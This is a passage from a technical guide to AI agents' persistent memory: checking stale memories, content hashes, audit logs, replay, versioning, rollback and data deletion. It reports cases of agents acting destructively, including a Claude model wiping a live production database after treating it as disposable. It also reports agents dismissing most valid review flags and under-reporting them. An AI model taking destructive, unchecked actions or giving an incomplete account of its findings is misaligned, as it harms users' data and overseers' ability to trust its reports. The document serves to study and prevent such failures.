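4. If the code contradicts the memory, or the cited lines don't exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the memory holds and is useful, the agent can store it again, which refreshes its timestamp.

5. Copilot deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. According to the documentation from GitHub as of June 2026, the timer may restart when Copilot validates and uses the entry. The feature was still a public preview then, so these rules may change.

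Expiry removes memories that go unused, whether or not they are true. A warning about a yearly task would expire long before the task came up again, while an outdated fact could survive if agents kept using it and it kept passing the check.

According to the documentation, Copilot uses only validated facts. GitHub's engineering account describes the check as an instruction in the agent's prompt and mentions nothing that would stop an agent from skipping it. Users' personal preferences get a weaker check. Their citations may include quotations from the user, but there is no code to compare a preference with, so Copilot uses its "best judgment" about whether it still applies.

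#### What GitHub's tests measured

GitHub tested the checks by planting memories in repositories that contradicted the code and had citations to irrelevant or nonexistent lines. In every case, the agents read the citations, found the contradiction and corrected the memory. GitHub doesn't give the number of cases, and they were easy ones because the citations visibly failed to support the claims.

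A citation is harder to judge when the cited line stays the same but its meaning changes. Suppose an agent stores a memory that the nightly cleanup is safe and cites the line `cleanup_target = "db-2"`. On day 30, db-2 becomes the production database, but the line doesn't change. An agent that checks the citation on day 31 finds the line unchanged and may treat the memory as confirmed. A code change can cause the same problem if the cited line calls a function in another file and someone changes that function.

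GitHub also ran an A/B test with real developers, giving only some of them agents with memory. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) with memory and 83% without it. For the code review agent, positive feedback on comments was 77% with memory and 75% without. Both differences were statistically significant ($p < 0.00001$).

These results show the effect of the memory system as a whole, but not how much the checks contributed, because no group had memory without checks. An earlier test has the same limitation. In that test, GitHub filled the memory with facts from past tasks, including an unusually large share from abandoned branches. Memory raised the precision of code review (the share of its findings that were right) by 3% and its recall (the share of real problems it found) by 4%. To learn whether the checks are worth doing, a builder would need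 a third group with the same memories and no instruction to verify them.

### Which memories agents choose to check

Copilot's method assumes that the agent can check every memory it uses, which becomes expensive when there are many. At the earlier estimate of $0.025 per check in a 100,000-token context, checking 50 memories one at a time would add at least $1.25 to a task. If the agent checks only a few memories, it has to choose well which ones to check.

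*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests how agents choose. In the main scenario, an agent responsible for a company's growth inherits six one-line memories. One is the conclusion of an experiment recorded on day 31: a discount brought in new customers but hurt renewals, and the company shouldn't repeat it. On day 68, a new analysis found that the loss of renewals had been a measurement error, and the discount was approved, but nobody updated the memory.

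On day 76, the agent may request the source records of two memories. If it requests the record about the discount, the archive also returns the new analysis. On day 79, a competitor cuts its prices again, which makes the discount tempting. The agent then chooses one of five actions, and its decision counts as correct if it agrees with the current record.

In the main runs, six Claude and GPT models inspected the source of the constraint in 20.1% of cases in the first run and 23.1% in a repeat. Picking two memories at random would have included it 33% of the time. When the constraint was outdated, the models still followed it in 77.3% and 74.7% of cases, respectively. The rate was also 74.7% in a second scenario, where an outdated memory advised against a supplier whose deliveries had since improved.

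The agents had no trouble using the new analysis once they saw it. In the first run, all 32 that requested the right record decided correctly, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't. When Nakayashiki replaced one of the agent's two choices with the outdated constraint, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, and from 92 to 247 out of 250 across ten further models. Decisions hardly changed when the archive returned an unrelated record instead, so the benefit didn't come simply from receiving an extra document.

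Redirecting a check this way requires knowing in advance which memory is outdated. The experiment therefore shows how many errors better-chosen checks could prevent, but not how to choose them. The averages also hide large differences between models. In the first run, Claude Opus 5 never inspected the constraint, while Claude Sonnet 5 did in 76% of cases.

A larger budget solved most of the problem in this small store.

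| Checks allowed, out of six memories | Agents that inspected the constraint | Expected from random choice | Gain in correct decisions from redirecting one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | Not tested |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 points |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 54.0 points |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 points |

#### A one-sentence rule

Nakayashiki also tried a rule that told the agents to "prefer inherited memories that state a limit or prohibition" on one of the possible actions. The rule didn't identify the outdated memory, because the store contained three such memories and only one was outdated. With two checks and the rule, the agents made the correct decision in all 150 cases where the constraint was outdated, compared with 16 of 150 without the rule. A similar sentence that told them to prefer the oldest memories made no difference.

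Allowing two checks among three constraints is generous, since a random choice would include the outdated one two times in three. With a single check, the agents chose it in 43.7% of cases, against 33% for a random choice. The rule leads agents to constraints, but it is much less reliable at helping them pick the outdated one.

Dates did little to help agents decide which memories to check. In one test, each memory showed the date of its latest source record, and three of the six memories had a newer record than the one they were based on. Agents chose the outdated constraint 4 points less often with the dates than without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Murshed found that dates help a model choose between two versions of a fact when it can see both. In this test, the agent saw only the old version, so it could tell from the date that a source had changed but not whether the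 change mattered.

In a follow-up, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026), Nakayashiki added a "verify this first" field to the store. Its wording strongly affected some models. Opus 5 followed the field in none of 40 cases when it contained only a memory's ID, and in all 40 when it described what kind of memory to check. When the ID was added after the description, Opus 5 never followed the field in a rerun. It followed the field again when a further line endorsed it. The GPT-5.6 models followed both the ID and the description.

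Across six models, the description beat the ID by 35 points. On nine other models, the gap was only 7 points and didn't meet the test's criterion. The description also moved Opus 5's decisions towards the current record and Claude Fable 5.1's away from it. A builder who adopts a checking rule should therefore test its exact wording with the model in use, look at the model's decisions as well as its checks, and repeat the test after changing the model.

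#### Limits of the scenario

These are constructed cases with six memories, and the experimenter decided which one was outdated, so they can't show how often constraints become outdated in real use. One request always revealed the correction, whereas a coding agent may have to search several systems and find nothing conclusive. The rule worked in a store where the outdated constraint applied to the tempting action. In another store, an agent following the rule could use its checks on constraints that are still valid.

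The experiment also differs from the db-2 example in that Nakayashiki's agents avoided something that had become acceptable, while the agent on day 31 may do something that has become dangerous. In a version closer to the db-2 example, the discount really was harmful but the memory left out the warning. Agents inspected the memory's source more often, in 66.9% of cases in the first run. They still chose the harmful discount in 32 of 150 cases when they picked their own checks, but in none when they always received the source record.

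### Tying a check to the exact content

Software can do part of the checking without relying on a model to choose. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) stores a hash of the content behind each claim. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it almost certainly changes if any character of the text changes.

Suppose an agent has verified that the price for VIP customers is calculated correctly. EA-Graph follows the names in the code to the table entry that holds the VIP rate and saves a hash of that entry. When a new version of the code arrives, EA-Graph computes the hash again. The claim is unaffected if the hash matches and needs review if it differs. If the entry changed but its new value isn't available, the claim is "unprovable", and the agent should report this and keep the last verified value instead of guessing.

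Fingerprinting single entries instead of whole files avoids flagging many claims that an update didn't affect, because files mix related and unrelated content. Hsu and colleagues tested the method on seven generated projects, each with 96 verified claims. An update affected about 17 claims per project, but flagging every claim that depended on a changed file would have marked about 88.

Agents had to sort the claims after the update. They had either EA-Graph, prose notes on what someone had verified and where, or no record. An agent scores 1 only if it flags every claim that needs flagging and no others.

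| Model | EA-Graph, median | Prose notes, median | No record, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.270 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 1.000 |

With the smaller Haiku model, EA-Graph scored higher than both alternatives in all seven projects, and prose notes were no better than having no notes. Sonnet often worked out the changes itself by comparing the new code with the program it was maintaining, so the differences in its results were inconclusive. Each combination ran only once per project, and Hsu and colleagues didn't measure the cost. Real code is likely to be harder to trace than these generated projects.

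Copilot's citations, as GitHub describes them, record the evidence's file name and line number but not its text, so they have the same gap as the prose notes. The agent can compare the current line with the stored fact, which is enough if the line states the fact plainly. If it doesn't, a stored hash or short quotation would at least let the agent check whether the line had changed.

A fingerprint still misses changes in anything it doesn't cover, such as an unrecorded helper function that a claim depends on. *Executable Code Knowledge* (Gao, 2026) adds tests to the fingerprints. Developers attach a description and test commands to important functions, and a description counts as valid only if its fingerprints match and its tests pass. The fingerprints flagged 50 relevant changes and ignored 17 unrelated edits in the same files. A fixed copy of the same rules detected none of the 50 changes,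 as expected, because it had no link to the code. Gao notes that passing tests don't prove that the description is true.

A correct check also doesn't guarantee that the agent will act sensibly. In one Haiku session, EA-Graph identified every claim that needed review, but the agent found reasons to dismiss most of the results and reported only 22% of them. In another, the agent classified every claim correctly, then rewrote the program so badly that it went from passing 520 of 576 tests to passing none.

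### Spending a limited number of checks

A check is worth making if it prevents more expected loss than it costs:

$$p\,d\,L > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the memory is outdated, $d$ the chance that the check would reveal this, $L$ the loss if the agent acts on it, and $c$ the cost of the check. Take $c$ = $0.025 and $d$ = 0.9. An outdated test command that costs two extra calls, or about $0.05, isn't worth checking in advance even if it is outdated one time in five, because the expected saving is less than a cent. If a wrong reset of db-2 would cost $10,000, a 1% chance that the memory is outdated makes the check worth $90.

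The figures are invented, but the gap between them suggests an order. Nobody has tested the order as a whole.

1. Let software check whatever it can at the start of a session. It can confirm that named files exist, compare hashes, and mark failed memories before the agent reads them. This takes no model calls, so it can cover the whole store.

2. Before the agent deletes, overwrites or resets anything, have it check the live target, however recent the memory is. Don't count this towards the limit. For db-2, the agent should look up the database's current status and what is connected to it.

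3. Use the next checks on memories that permit or forbid one of the actions under consideration. Nakayashiki's rule covers only limits and prohibitions. Adding permissions is an extension for cases like db-2, where the outdated statement allowed too much.

4. Then check facts that several steps of the plan depend on, since one outdated fact can spoil all of them.

5. Among the rest, prefer facts that change often and that nobody has checked for a long time. This requires a "last checked" date separate from the date of the last edit.

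6. Leave out memories whose errors would show at once and do no harm. A wrong file path produces an error message, while a changed value in a table may produce wrong results that nobody notices.

7. Save what each check found, with its date and the evidence. If the agent can't settle whether a memory is still true, it should ask someone or choose an action it can undo.

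## Tracing an action back to the memories behind it

Checks won't catch every outdated memory. Suppose the agent resets db-2 on day 31 and deletes customer data. To find out why, a reviewer has to answer four questions:

1. What did the memory contain?
2. Where did each memory come from?
3. What did the model read when it acted?
4. Did that text change what the agent did?

| Question | Append-only history | Capped layered memory | Vector retrieval |
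|---|---|---|---|
| What did the memory contain? | Every record is in the log | The files show today's contents; older contents need saved versions | An export shows today's items; older contents need saved versions |
| Where did each memory come from? | Each record can name its speaker and time | Known only if the note names a source that still exists | Known only if the metadata names the source message |
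| What did the model read? | Known if the log includes the prompt, loaded files and summaries | Needs the index as it was that day and a list of the notes the agent opened | Needs the query, the results and their versions |
| Did that text change the action? | Not from the record alone | Not from the record alone | Not from the record alone |

Readable files show what an agent has stored, but after an edit the earlier text is gone unless someone saved a copy. In Claude Code, the transcript shows which topic files the agent opened, because it contains everything that passes through a tool. Files that load automatically need a separate record. A builder can attach a script to Claude Code's InstructionsLoaded event to log which files loaded, when and why. The documentation describes this event for CLAUDE.md and rule files but not for the MEMORY.md index, so a builder should also save a copy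 of the index when each session starts.

A log has to be complete to show what the model read. *ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a log that Codex, Grok and Claude Code can share, so that one agent can continue another's work. The log records the visible conversation but not tool calls or hidden context. A reviewer could find the day 1 remark about db-2 there, but not a file that the agent read just before the reset.

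Repeating a vector search later doesn't reliably show which memories the agent received, because the store may have gained or lost items and a new embedding model can change the ranking. The harness therefore has to log each query and its results when the search runs.

Even a complete record doesn't show what caused an action. The agent may have reset db-2 because of the day 1 note, because the user asked it to clean up test data, or both. Someone has to rerun the decision without the note to tell these apart. A link from the note to its source doesn't establish the cause either, since agents often act without opening the source.

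Research on agent memory covers retrieval and writing more than audit. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, counting each work under every stage it covers. Of these, 269 cover retrieval and 200 cover writing, but only 88 cover audit, 66 forgetting and 27 rollback. The real imbalance may be larger, because most of their searches targeted work on audit, deletion and similar subjects. They also point out that an audit depends on information the system saved earlier, and that compaction can lose this information when a summary keeps a statement but drops its source.

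### Rebuilding an agent's state from its log

In event sourcing, a program saves every change as an event and computes its current state from those events. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, applies this design to agents in a system called ActiveGraph. Its log holds the goals, rules, model calls, tool results and everything the agent produces. If $S_n$ is the state after event $e_n$, and $f$ is the rule for applying one event, then

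$$S_n = f(S_{n-1}, e_n).$$

Suppose event 40 records db-2 as a test database and event 900 records it as production. Applying the events through 900 gives the current status, and stopping at 899 gives what the agent had stored just before the correction. The agent never edits the state directly, so the state always matches the log.

Each event has an ID, a type, its contents, a time and the name of whoever or whatever produced it. It can also have the ID of the event that caused it. A reviewer can follow these links back from the reset to the model call that proposed it, then to the user's request.

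Model calls complicate this, because the same prompt can produce different responses. ActiveGraph handles them as follows.

1. During the original run, it computes a hash of each complete request, including the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. It saves the response under that hash.

2. During a strict replay, it runs the program's steps again. When a step makes a model request, ActiveGraph computes the hash of that request.

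3. If the hash matches a saved one, it returns the saved response without calling the model. It treats tool calls in the same way.

4. It compares each new event with the original and reports the first difference.

A strict replay also exposes hidden inputs. If a step read the computer's clock directly, for example, the replay would produce a different event, and ActiveGraph would report where the difference began. Nothing stops a developer from writing such a step, so the problem appears only when someone runs a replay.

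In Nakajima's demonstration, an agent researches three companies and writes an investment memo on each. One run produces 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Every claim links to its evidence and to the model request that produced it. Two runs gave identical logs, but the demonstration uses saved model responses from the start, so this shows that the replay mechanism works, not that a live agent would behave the same way twice. Nakajima doesn't test whether the design helps agents do better work.

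ActiveGraph has no checkpoints, so replaying a run with a million events means processing all of them. Replaying the db-2 reset would take the tool's result from the log, so it wouldn't reset the database again, but it also wouldn't restore the customer data.

#### What replay leaves unexplained

An exact replay returns the saved response without running the model, so it can't show why the model chose that response. For db-2, the replay can show that the model received the day 1 note and then ordered the reset, but it would look the same if the note had not affected the decision.

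ActiveGraph can also fork a run, starting a new branch from a chosen event. Forking a 200-step run at step 150 reuses the saved responses for the first 149 steps and makes new calls only from step 150 on. A reviewer could fork the day 31 session just before the db-2 note entered the prompt and continue without it. A single different outcome could be due to chance, so the comparison needs several runs with the note and several without.

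#### L3M and Springdrift

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that relies on an append-only log, which it uses to compute the model's view of a conversation. The log's first record is the system prompt, and like OpenHands, L3M keeps the original messages after compaction. If a user rewinds the agent, L3M adds a record of the rewind instead of deleting what came after. However, L3M also adds a few notes to each request, depending on the model, and doesn't save them in the log. To reproduce a request exactly, a reviewer needs the log, those notes and the version of the software that formatted the request.

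L3M saves the record of an action before starting it. If the process crashes halfway through the db-2 reset, the log shows that the agent had ordered the reset, but may not show whether the reset finished.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) divides memory among ten append-only stores, including stores for facts, tasks, past cases and email. A separate log records every model call, tool call and safety decision. Each request starts a tree of these records, so a reviewer can trace a stored fact back to the request in which the agent saved it. The agent can search the same records to diagnose its own errors.

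Springdrift also shows why an unchanged record isn't enough to establish what the model read. It reduces confidence in a fact each time it reads it, using

$$c_t = c_0\,2^{-t/h},$$

where $c_0$ is the original confidence, $t$ the fact's age and $h$ the half-life, 30 days by default. A fact saved with a confidence of 0.8 has a confidence of 0.4 a month later, although nothing in the store has changed. A reviewer therefore needs the time of the read as well as the record. The evidence for Springdrift comes from one user over 23 days, so it is a demonstration that such records are possible, not a test of whether they shorten investigations.

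### Version control for memory

Keeping the memory directory in a Git repository gives a builder much of this history without an event-sourced agent. Git, the version control system most software projects use, saves each change as a commit with its author, time and previous version. A reviewer can then open the db-2 note as it stood on day 31 and see which commit last changed it.

*GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, H S and Krishnan, 2026) compared Git with other kinds of storage for an agent's memory. The table gives average times and total storage for 40 short lessons from past problems.

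| Memory | Write time | Read time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown file | 0.51 ms | 0.00 ms | 69 KB |
| Graph | 0.14 ms | 0.35 ms | 184 KB |
| Git | 15.4 ms | 48.0 ms | 191 KB |
| Vector database | 30.4 ms | 20.3 ms | 656 KB |

Git was much slower than a plain file, but a model call usually takes seconds, so a user wouldn't notice the difference. Forty lessons are too few to show how long searching years of commits would take.

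None of the stores reliably improved accuracy on new problems. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 66.6% without memory, 65.8% with Git, 66.8% with a Markdown file and 68.2% with a vector database. All these differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Git runs from 4.2 points worse to 2.4 points better, so a small loss is possible. In an earlier trial with 40 science questions, Git appeared to add 15 points, but with 98 questions the gain was 1 point.

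Memory did help when it contained a nearly identical problem. The 7-billion-parameter model then gained 12 to 13.5 points, and a 32-billion-parameter model gained 22.5 to 28.5. Neither model gained from a solved problem that used the same method with different numbers. These tests used worked examples and general lessons, so they don't imply that project memory is useless. Project memory holds facts such as the status of db-2, which no model can work out by reasoning.

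The argument for Git therefore depends on what it records. Shekar and colleagues searched every commit for correct answers that had leaked into their agent's memory and found none. They acknowledge that an append-only text file with hashes and word search offers much of the same history. Git mainly adds a tested way to merge two agents' memories. When they gave two agents five contradictory lessons, Git reported all five as conflicts, whereas joining the files kept both versions without a warning.

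Git detects a conflict between two agents' memories only if both agents change the same file. If one agent writes "db-2 is for tests" in one file and the other writes "db-2 is production" in a different file, the merge succeeds and both statements remain. A shared memory should therefore have one file per subject.

Git also makes tampering easier to detect. Each commit's hash covers the previous commit's hash, so changing an old record changes every later hash. Someone with full access could still rewrite the whole history, so a reviewer needs a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere. Dos Santos Filho distinguishes "operational" auditability, which is enough to reconstruct ordinary work, from "forensic" auditability, which has to withstand a dispute over whether someone altered the log. The ESAA-Conversational log has no hash chain or signatures and offers only operational auditability.

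For agents that run on Anthropic's servers, every change to a file in a memory store creates a version that the agent can't alter, and the agent's reads appear in the session's event log, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists what each version records, including the time, the kind of change and who made it. If an agent made the change, the version records the session but not the person who started it, so a reviewer has to look up the session to find out more.

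### Rolling back a memory

Once a reviewer has found the mistaken memory, a developer can restore an earlier version. In Anthropic's memory stores, the developer does this by retrieving the old text and saving it again. This creates a new version, so the mistaken one stays in the history for as long as the store retains it.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lets users request a rollback in ordinary language. It saves a snapshot of the whole memory after every write, with a short description of what changed. When a user asks to return to the state before a certain update, ChronoMem searches the descriptions by keyword and by meaning, combines the two rankings, and uses another model to choose among the best matches. It then restores the chosen snapshot.

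Restoring the snapshot is straightforward, but ChronoMem often chose the wrong one.

| Benchmark | Right version chosen | Right version in the top five | Chosen version within two of the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 20.5% | 38.9% | 31.2% |
| MemoryAgentBench | 33.4% | 60.2% | 58.0% |

The test requests contained no dates or version numbers, but real users could often supply them. Even so, a system with this error rate should show the user a few candidate versions and what each would remove, then wait for the user to choose.

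Rollback still improved answers about the past. On LoCoMo, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.1% after a rollback, compared with 28.9% when it searched the unrestored memory. When Su and colleagues left the memory unchanged and told the model to answer as if the rollback had happened, it scored 2.3%. Rollback probably helped despite so many wrong choices because neighbouring versions have much in common.

ChronoMem removes all versions after the one it restores. If someone rolled the memory back to day 20 after the db-2 reset, they would delete the snapshot from day 31, which is the easiest way to see what the agent had stored when it acted. Rolling back the whole memory also discards correct memories from the same period. If only one fact is wrong, correcting that fact and keeping the history is safer.

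None of this reverses what the agent did outside its memory. Ding and colleagues distinguish between restoring stored information, repairing a half-finished task, and undoing an external action, such as a payment. Their count of 27 works on rollback includes all three. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeded after a memory became corrupted, or what resources it took.

### The costs of keeping records

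In the earlier 200-turn example, the harness sends 22.7 million tokens in total, so logging the full input of every call would take about 91 MB at four characters per token. Saving each piece of text once would take less than 1 MB, plus a list of the pieces in each call. Reading the log is harder than storing it. Springdrift's single user generated 24,035 log entries in 19 working days, more than 1,200 a day, so a reviewer needs links between entries to find the few that matter.

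#### Notes that outlive their evidence

By default, Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days but keeps memory files. The transcript from day 1, in which a developer called db-2 a test database, could therefore be gone by day 40, while the note based on it would still load through the index. A reviewer would find the statement but not who made it or under what conditions. The transcript of the reset on day 31 would be deleted about a month later.

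Users can change the 30-day limit, and Anthropic lists exceptions. For example, Claude Code normally keeps transcripts of sessions started in the desktop app, whatever their age. For important notes, the agent can save the speaker, the date and a short quotation in the topic file, so some evidence remains after the transcript is deleted. This also puts personal information in a file with no expiry date.

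Longer retention increases the harm from a leak. Claude Code stores transcripts as unencrypted text, protected only by file permissions. If a command prints a password, the password ends up in the transcript. Anthropic suggests blocking the agent from reading files that contain credentials, shortening the retention period, or turning transcripts off. Only the first reduces the risk without removing evidence a reviewer may need.

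#### Requests to delete personal data

The law may also require organisations to delete what they have logged. *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies. *Right to erasure*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, adds that the right isn't absolute and that organisations have one month to respond to a request.

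An append-only log makes such requests harder to meet. Blockchains have a similar problem, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) adopted guidelines on them. PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines* quotes the board's view that deletion "might be technically impracticable" when personal data is directly on a blockchain, and reports that organisations must design their systems to respect people's rights anyway. Mondaq's *Blockchain and GDPR* says the recommended solution is to keep personal data outside the permanent record, so that the data can be erased or its encryption key destroyed. A company that controls its own log can usually change it, so it has less excuse than a blockchain's users for not deleting the data.

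A builder can apply the same idea by encrypting each user's text with its own key and keeping only IDs, times and links in the permanent log. Destroying the key makes the text unreadable but preserves the sequence of events. The log shouldn't keep an ordinary hash of the text, because someone could guess a short statement and confirm it by computing the hash. Redacting a version in Anthropic's memory stores clears its text, file path, size and hash but keeps the record of who changed it and when.

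Deletion also limits replay, because the harness can't rebuild a request or confirm that its hash matches once the text is gone. The reviewer can still see when the agent read a memory, but not what the memory contained.

Ding and colleagues warn that deletion often removes one copy of a fact while summaries and other derived memories survive. Source links help find these copies because they lead from the original remark to the notes, index lines and embeddings based on it. Without them, a system has to search for the copies by their wording.

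### What to log for each action

The table lists the minimum record for an action that changes something, using the db-2 reset as an example.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Event ID, time and the event that caused it | Event 912, day 31 at 10:42, caused by the user's request in event 890 |
| Agent, session and requester | Sub-agent 2, session 57, the developer's user ID |
| Model, settings and harness version | The exact model version, not just "latest" |
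| Everything in the model's input, in order, with the ID and version of each item | System prompt, index version 14, `databases.md` version 3, compaction summary 2, the request |
| For each search: the query, filters, number of results, scores and index version | "Clean up the test data"; one result requested; day 1 memory returned with a score of 0.96 |
| Source of each memory: record, speaker and date | Message 212, a developer, day 1 |
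| Checks and approvals | No check of the live database; no approval |
| The model's response and the exact tool call | The reset command and its target, db-2 |
| Result, and how to undo it | Reset completed; location of the latest backup, if there is one |

The version numbers are useful only if the harness keeps the text they refer to for as long as a reviewer might need it. The harness should save all of the log entry except the result before the tool runs, so that a crash can't leave a changed database with no record of the decision. To test the record, a builder can ask someone who wasn't involved in an old action to reconstruct from the log what the model read.

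## Protecting files and live systems from wrong memories

When an agent only answers questions, a person can notice a mistake before acting on it. An agent that can edit files, deploy software or delete data may act on a wrong memory before anyone sees it. The damage depends on how easily someone can undo the action. Git can restore an edited file in seconds. A team can replace a bad deployment with the previous version, but can't take back emails that the bad version sent. A deleted database can be restored only from a backup, which won't include data added since it was made.

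Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells a developer's account of a case much like db-2. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands. The agent used Prisma, a database tool, and named the live database as the "shadow" database, a disposable copy that Prisma empties before rebuilding its structure. Prisma wiped all 22 tables, then rebuilt the database from an outdated folder of scripts that left out two of them. The developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources. The account doesn't attribute the wipe to a stored memory, but the agent treated a live database as disposable, just as an agent that resets db-2 on day 31 would.

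Outdated text can also cause damage when a person carries out the action. Amazon attributes one of its recent outages to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says none of the outages involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but that the reference was gone by the time of a meeting.

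### How often memory helps and harms coding work

*MemDev-Bench* measures how often memory turns a success into a failure and how often it turns a failure into a success. It contains 555 programming tasks from real software projects and 4,869 earlier tasks from the same projects. To limit cost, the experiments used only the 344 tasks from one of its two sources, all in Python. An agent without memory attempted each task three times. The memory tests used all 133 tasks it failed at least twice and 50 of the 211 it solved at least twice.

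For each test, the agent first worked through earlier tasks in chronological order while a memory system recorded what it did. The experimenters then froze the memory and ran the agent on the new task three times. The agent was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with Claude Code's own memory switched off. The experimenters also blocked searches for published solutions. With no memory system, the agent solved 73% of the 344 tasks with the block and 93% without it, often by finding the original fix online.

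The evaluation covered five memory systems: Mem0, MemOS, Claude-Mem, A-Mem (which links notes to one another) and Supermemory (which stores documents along with facts extracted from them). For comparison, another setup placed the complete records of the earlier tasks in the agent's context. The tables give results for the longest histories, which contain 13 to 35 earlier tasks. A step is one response from the model.

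| Memory, 133 harder tasks | Solved | Rescued | Harmed | Input tokens per task | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | – | – | About 6 million | 185 |
| Raw histories | 39.6% | 11.8% | 7.5% | 32.9 million | 113 |
| A-Mem | 41.6% | 13.2% | 6.9% | 6.5 million | 184 |
| Mem0 | 41.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% | 5.9 million | 166 |
| MemOS | 35.3% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 6.7 million | 189 |
| Supermemory | 39.3% | 11.2% | 7.2% | 6.2 million | 183 |
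| Claude-Mem | 42.6% | 12.1% | 4.8% | 6.2 million | 181 |

| Memory, 50 easier tasks | Solved | Rescued | Harmed | Input tokens per task | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | – | – | 3.1 million | 131 |
| Raw histories | 90.0% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 23.0 million | 81 |
| A-Mem | 93.3% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 3.6 million | 135 |
| Mem0 | 91.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.1 million | 123 |
| MemOS | 94.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.3 million | 135 |
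| Supermemory | 91.3% | 2.2% | 4.9% | 3.3 million | 131 |
| Claude-Mem | 96.7% | 4.0% | 1.3% | 3.0 million | 127 |

With three runs under each condition, every task gives nine pairs of one run with memory and one without. "Rescued" is the share of pairs in which only the run with memory succeeded, and "harmed" is the share in which only the run without memory did. It follows that

$$\text{solved with memory} = \text{solved without memory} + \text{rescued} - \text{harmed}.$$

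Chance accounts for part of both rates, because an agent doesn't solve the same tasks every time. A memory with no effect would still rescue and harm some runs, in about equal numbers, and MemOS shows this pattern in both tables. The other four systems helped on the harder tasks. On the easier ones, where the agent had little to gain, only Claude-Mem raised the share of tasks solved, and with 50 tasks that could easily be due to chance.

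Raw histories cut the number of steps by more than a third. The agent searched and read less, probably because the records preserved which files it had inspected, what it had tried and how the tests had turned out, details that memory systems often drop. But on the harder tasks, raw histories used roughly five times as many input tokens as the other setups. They used about 290,000 tokens per step, against 35,000 with A-Mem, so they need a model with a very large context window. The token counts exclude memory building, and this omission favours the five memory systems.

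Raw records were riskier when the history included unrelated tasks. On the easier tasks, raw records harmed 0.7% of pairs when every earlier task was related to the new one, 4.2% when some were unrelated, and 6.7% with the longest histories.

#### Why memory caused failures

Reading the agents' work gives stronger evidence of harm. The experimenters took 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory, and read the runs that failed with a memory system. They counted a failure only if memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision or edit, and found 115 such failures, about 3% of the runs on those tasks.

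The agents tended to reuse a remembered solution without checking whether it applied. Most often, they used an old fix in the wrong component or at the wrong stage, sometimes after finding the right file. In other cases, the old fix relied on assumptions that didn't hold for the new task, or the agent changed more than the task required. Some agents kept using the remembered approach after test results contradicted it. A check like Copilot's, which compares a memory with the code it cites, could miss many of these failures, because a memory can accurately describe an earlier fix that doesn't suit the new task.

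Memory mainly improved the agent's edits. On 68 tasks that the agent never solved without memory, memory rarely helped it find more of the files that needed changing. But agents with memory or raw histories passed 23% to 29% of the tests for the requested change, compared with 18% for agents without either. A builder can therefore let the agent start from an old solution and have it state why the solution fits before it edits anything.

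These results come from one agent and one model, and a stronger model might reassess its memories more often. None of the five systems is a plain capped index like MEMORY.md. Claude-Mem comes closest, since it loads a short overview and lets the agent open the details. In a broader test, 29 other memory systems each ran once on 150 tasks and scored from 46.0% to 52.7%, compared with 47.8% without memory. A simple baseline that uses SQLite's word search scored 50.0%, so elaborate storage brought little advantage.

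The benchmark also ran every task in an isolated copy of the project, so a harmful memory led to a failed fix that someone could discard. On a live system, the same error could have lasting consequences.

### Repairing the record behind a proposed action

In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting errors of this kind in real work. They sampled 100 sessions from a public collection of coding-agent conversations and had a language model look for chains in which an agent acted on an earlier fact and the action had a visible consequence, with evidence along the way that the fact no longer applied. The model proposed 60 chains, and 40 remained after a check of the cited passages and their order. The consequences included failed tasks, user corrections and unsafe changes. These chains are unconfirmed candidates and come mostly from one family of agents, so they don't give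 a failure rate for coding agents in general.

Blocking a bad action leaves the wrong record in memory, where it can lead to the same proposal the next day. The authors' system, also called StateWise, therefore corrects the record before the agent acts. It first has to find out which record matters. If $T$ is the task, $S$ the set of retrieved records and $P$ the planner, a record $r$ is decision-critical when removing it changes the proposed action:

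$$P(T, S \setminus \{r\}) \neq P(T, S).$$

StateWise can also change a record instead of removing it. For db-2, the method would work as follows.

1. The agent proposes to reset db-2. StateWise pauses the command and selects the records connected with its target, settings or scope.

2. It removes or changes one of these records at a time and has the agent plan again. If the agent no longer proposes the reset without the note "db-2 is the test database", the note is decision-critical.

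3. It checks whether the note still holds. For facts that a program can observe, it uses a read-only command, such as one that looks up the database's current role. For intentions and preferences, it asks the developer a specific question.

4. It marks the note as valid, defective or unresolved. If the note is defective, StateWise replaces its current value and keeps the old one along with the evidence for the change.

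5. The agent plans again from the corrected memory. A separate check compares the new plan with the records, the safety rules and the agent's permissions. If a record that the plan needs is still unresolved, the agent stops.

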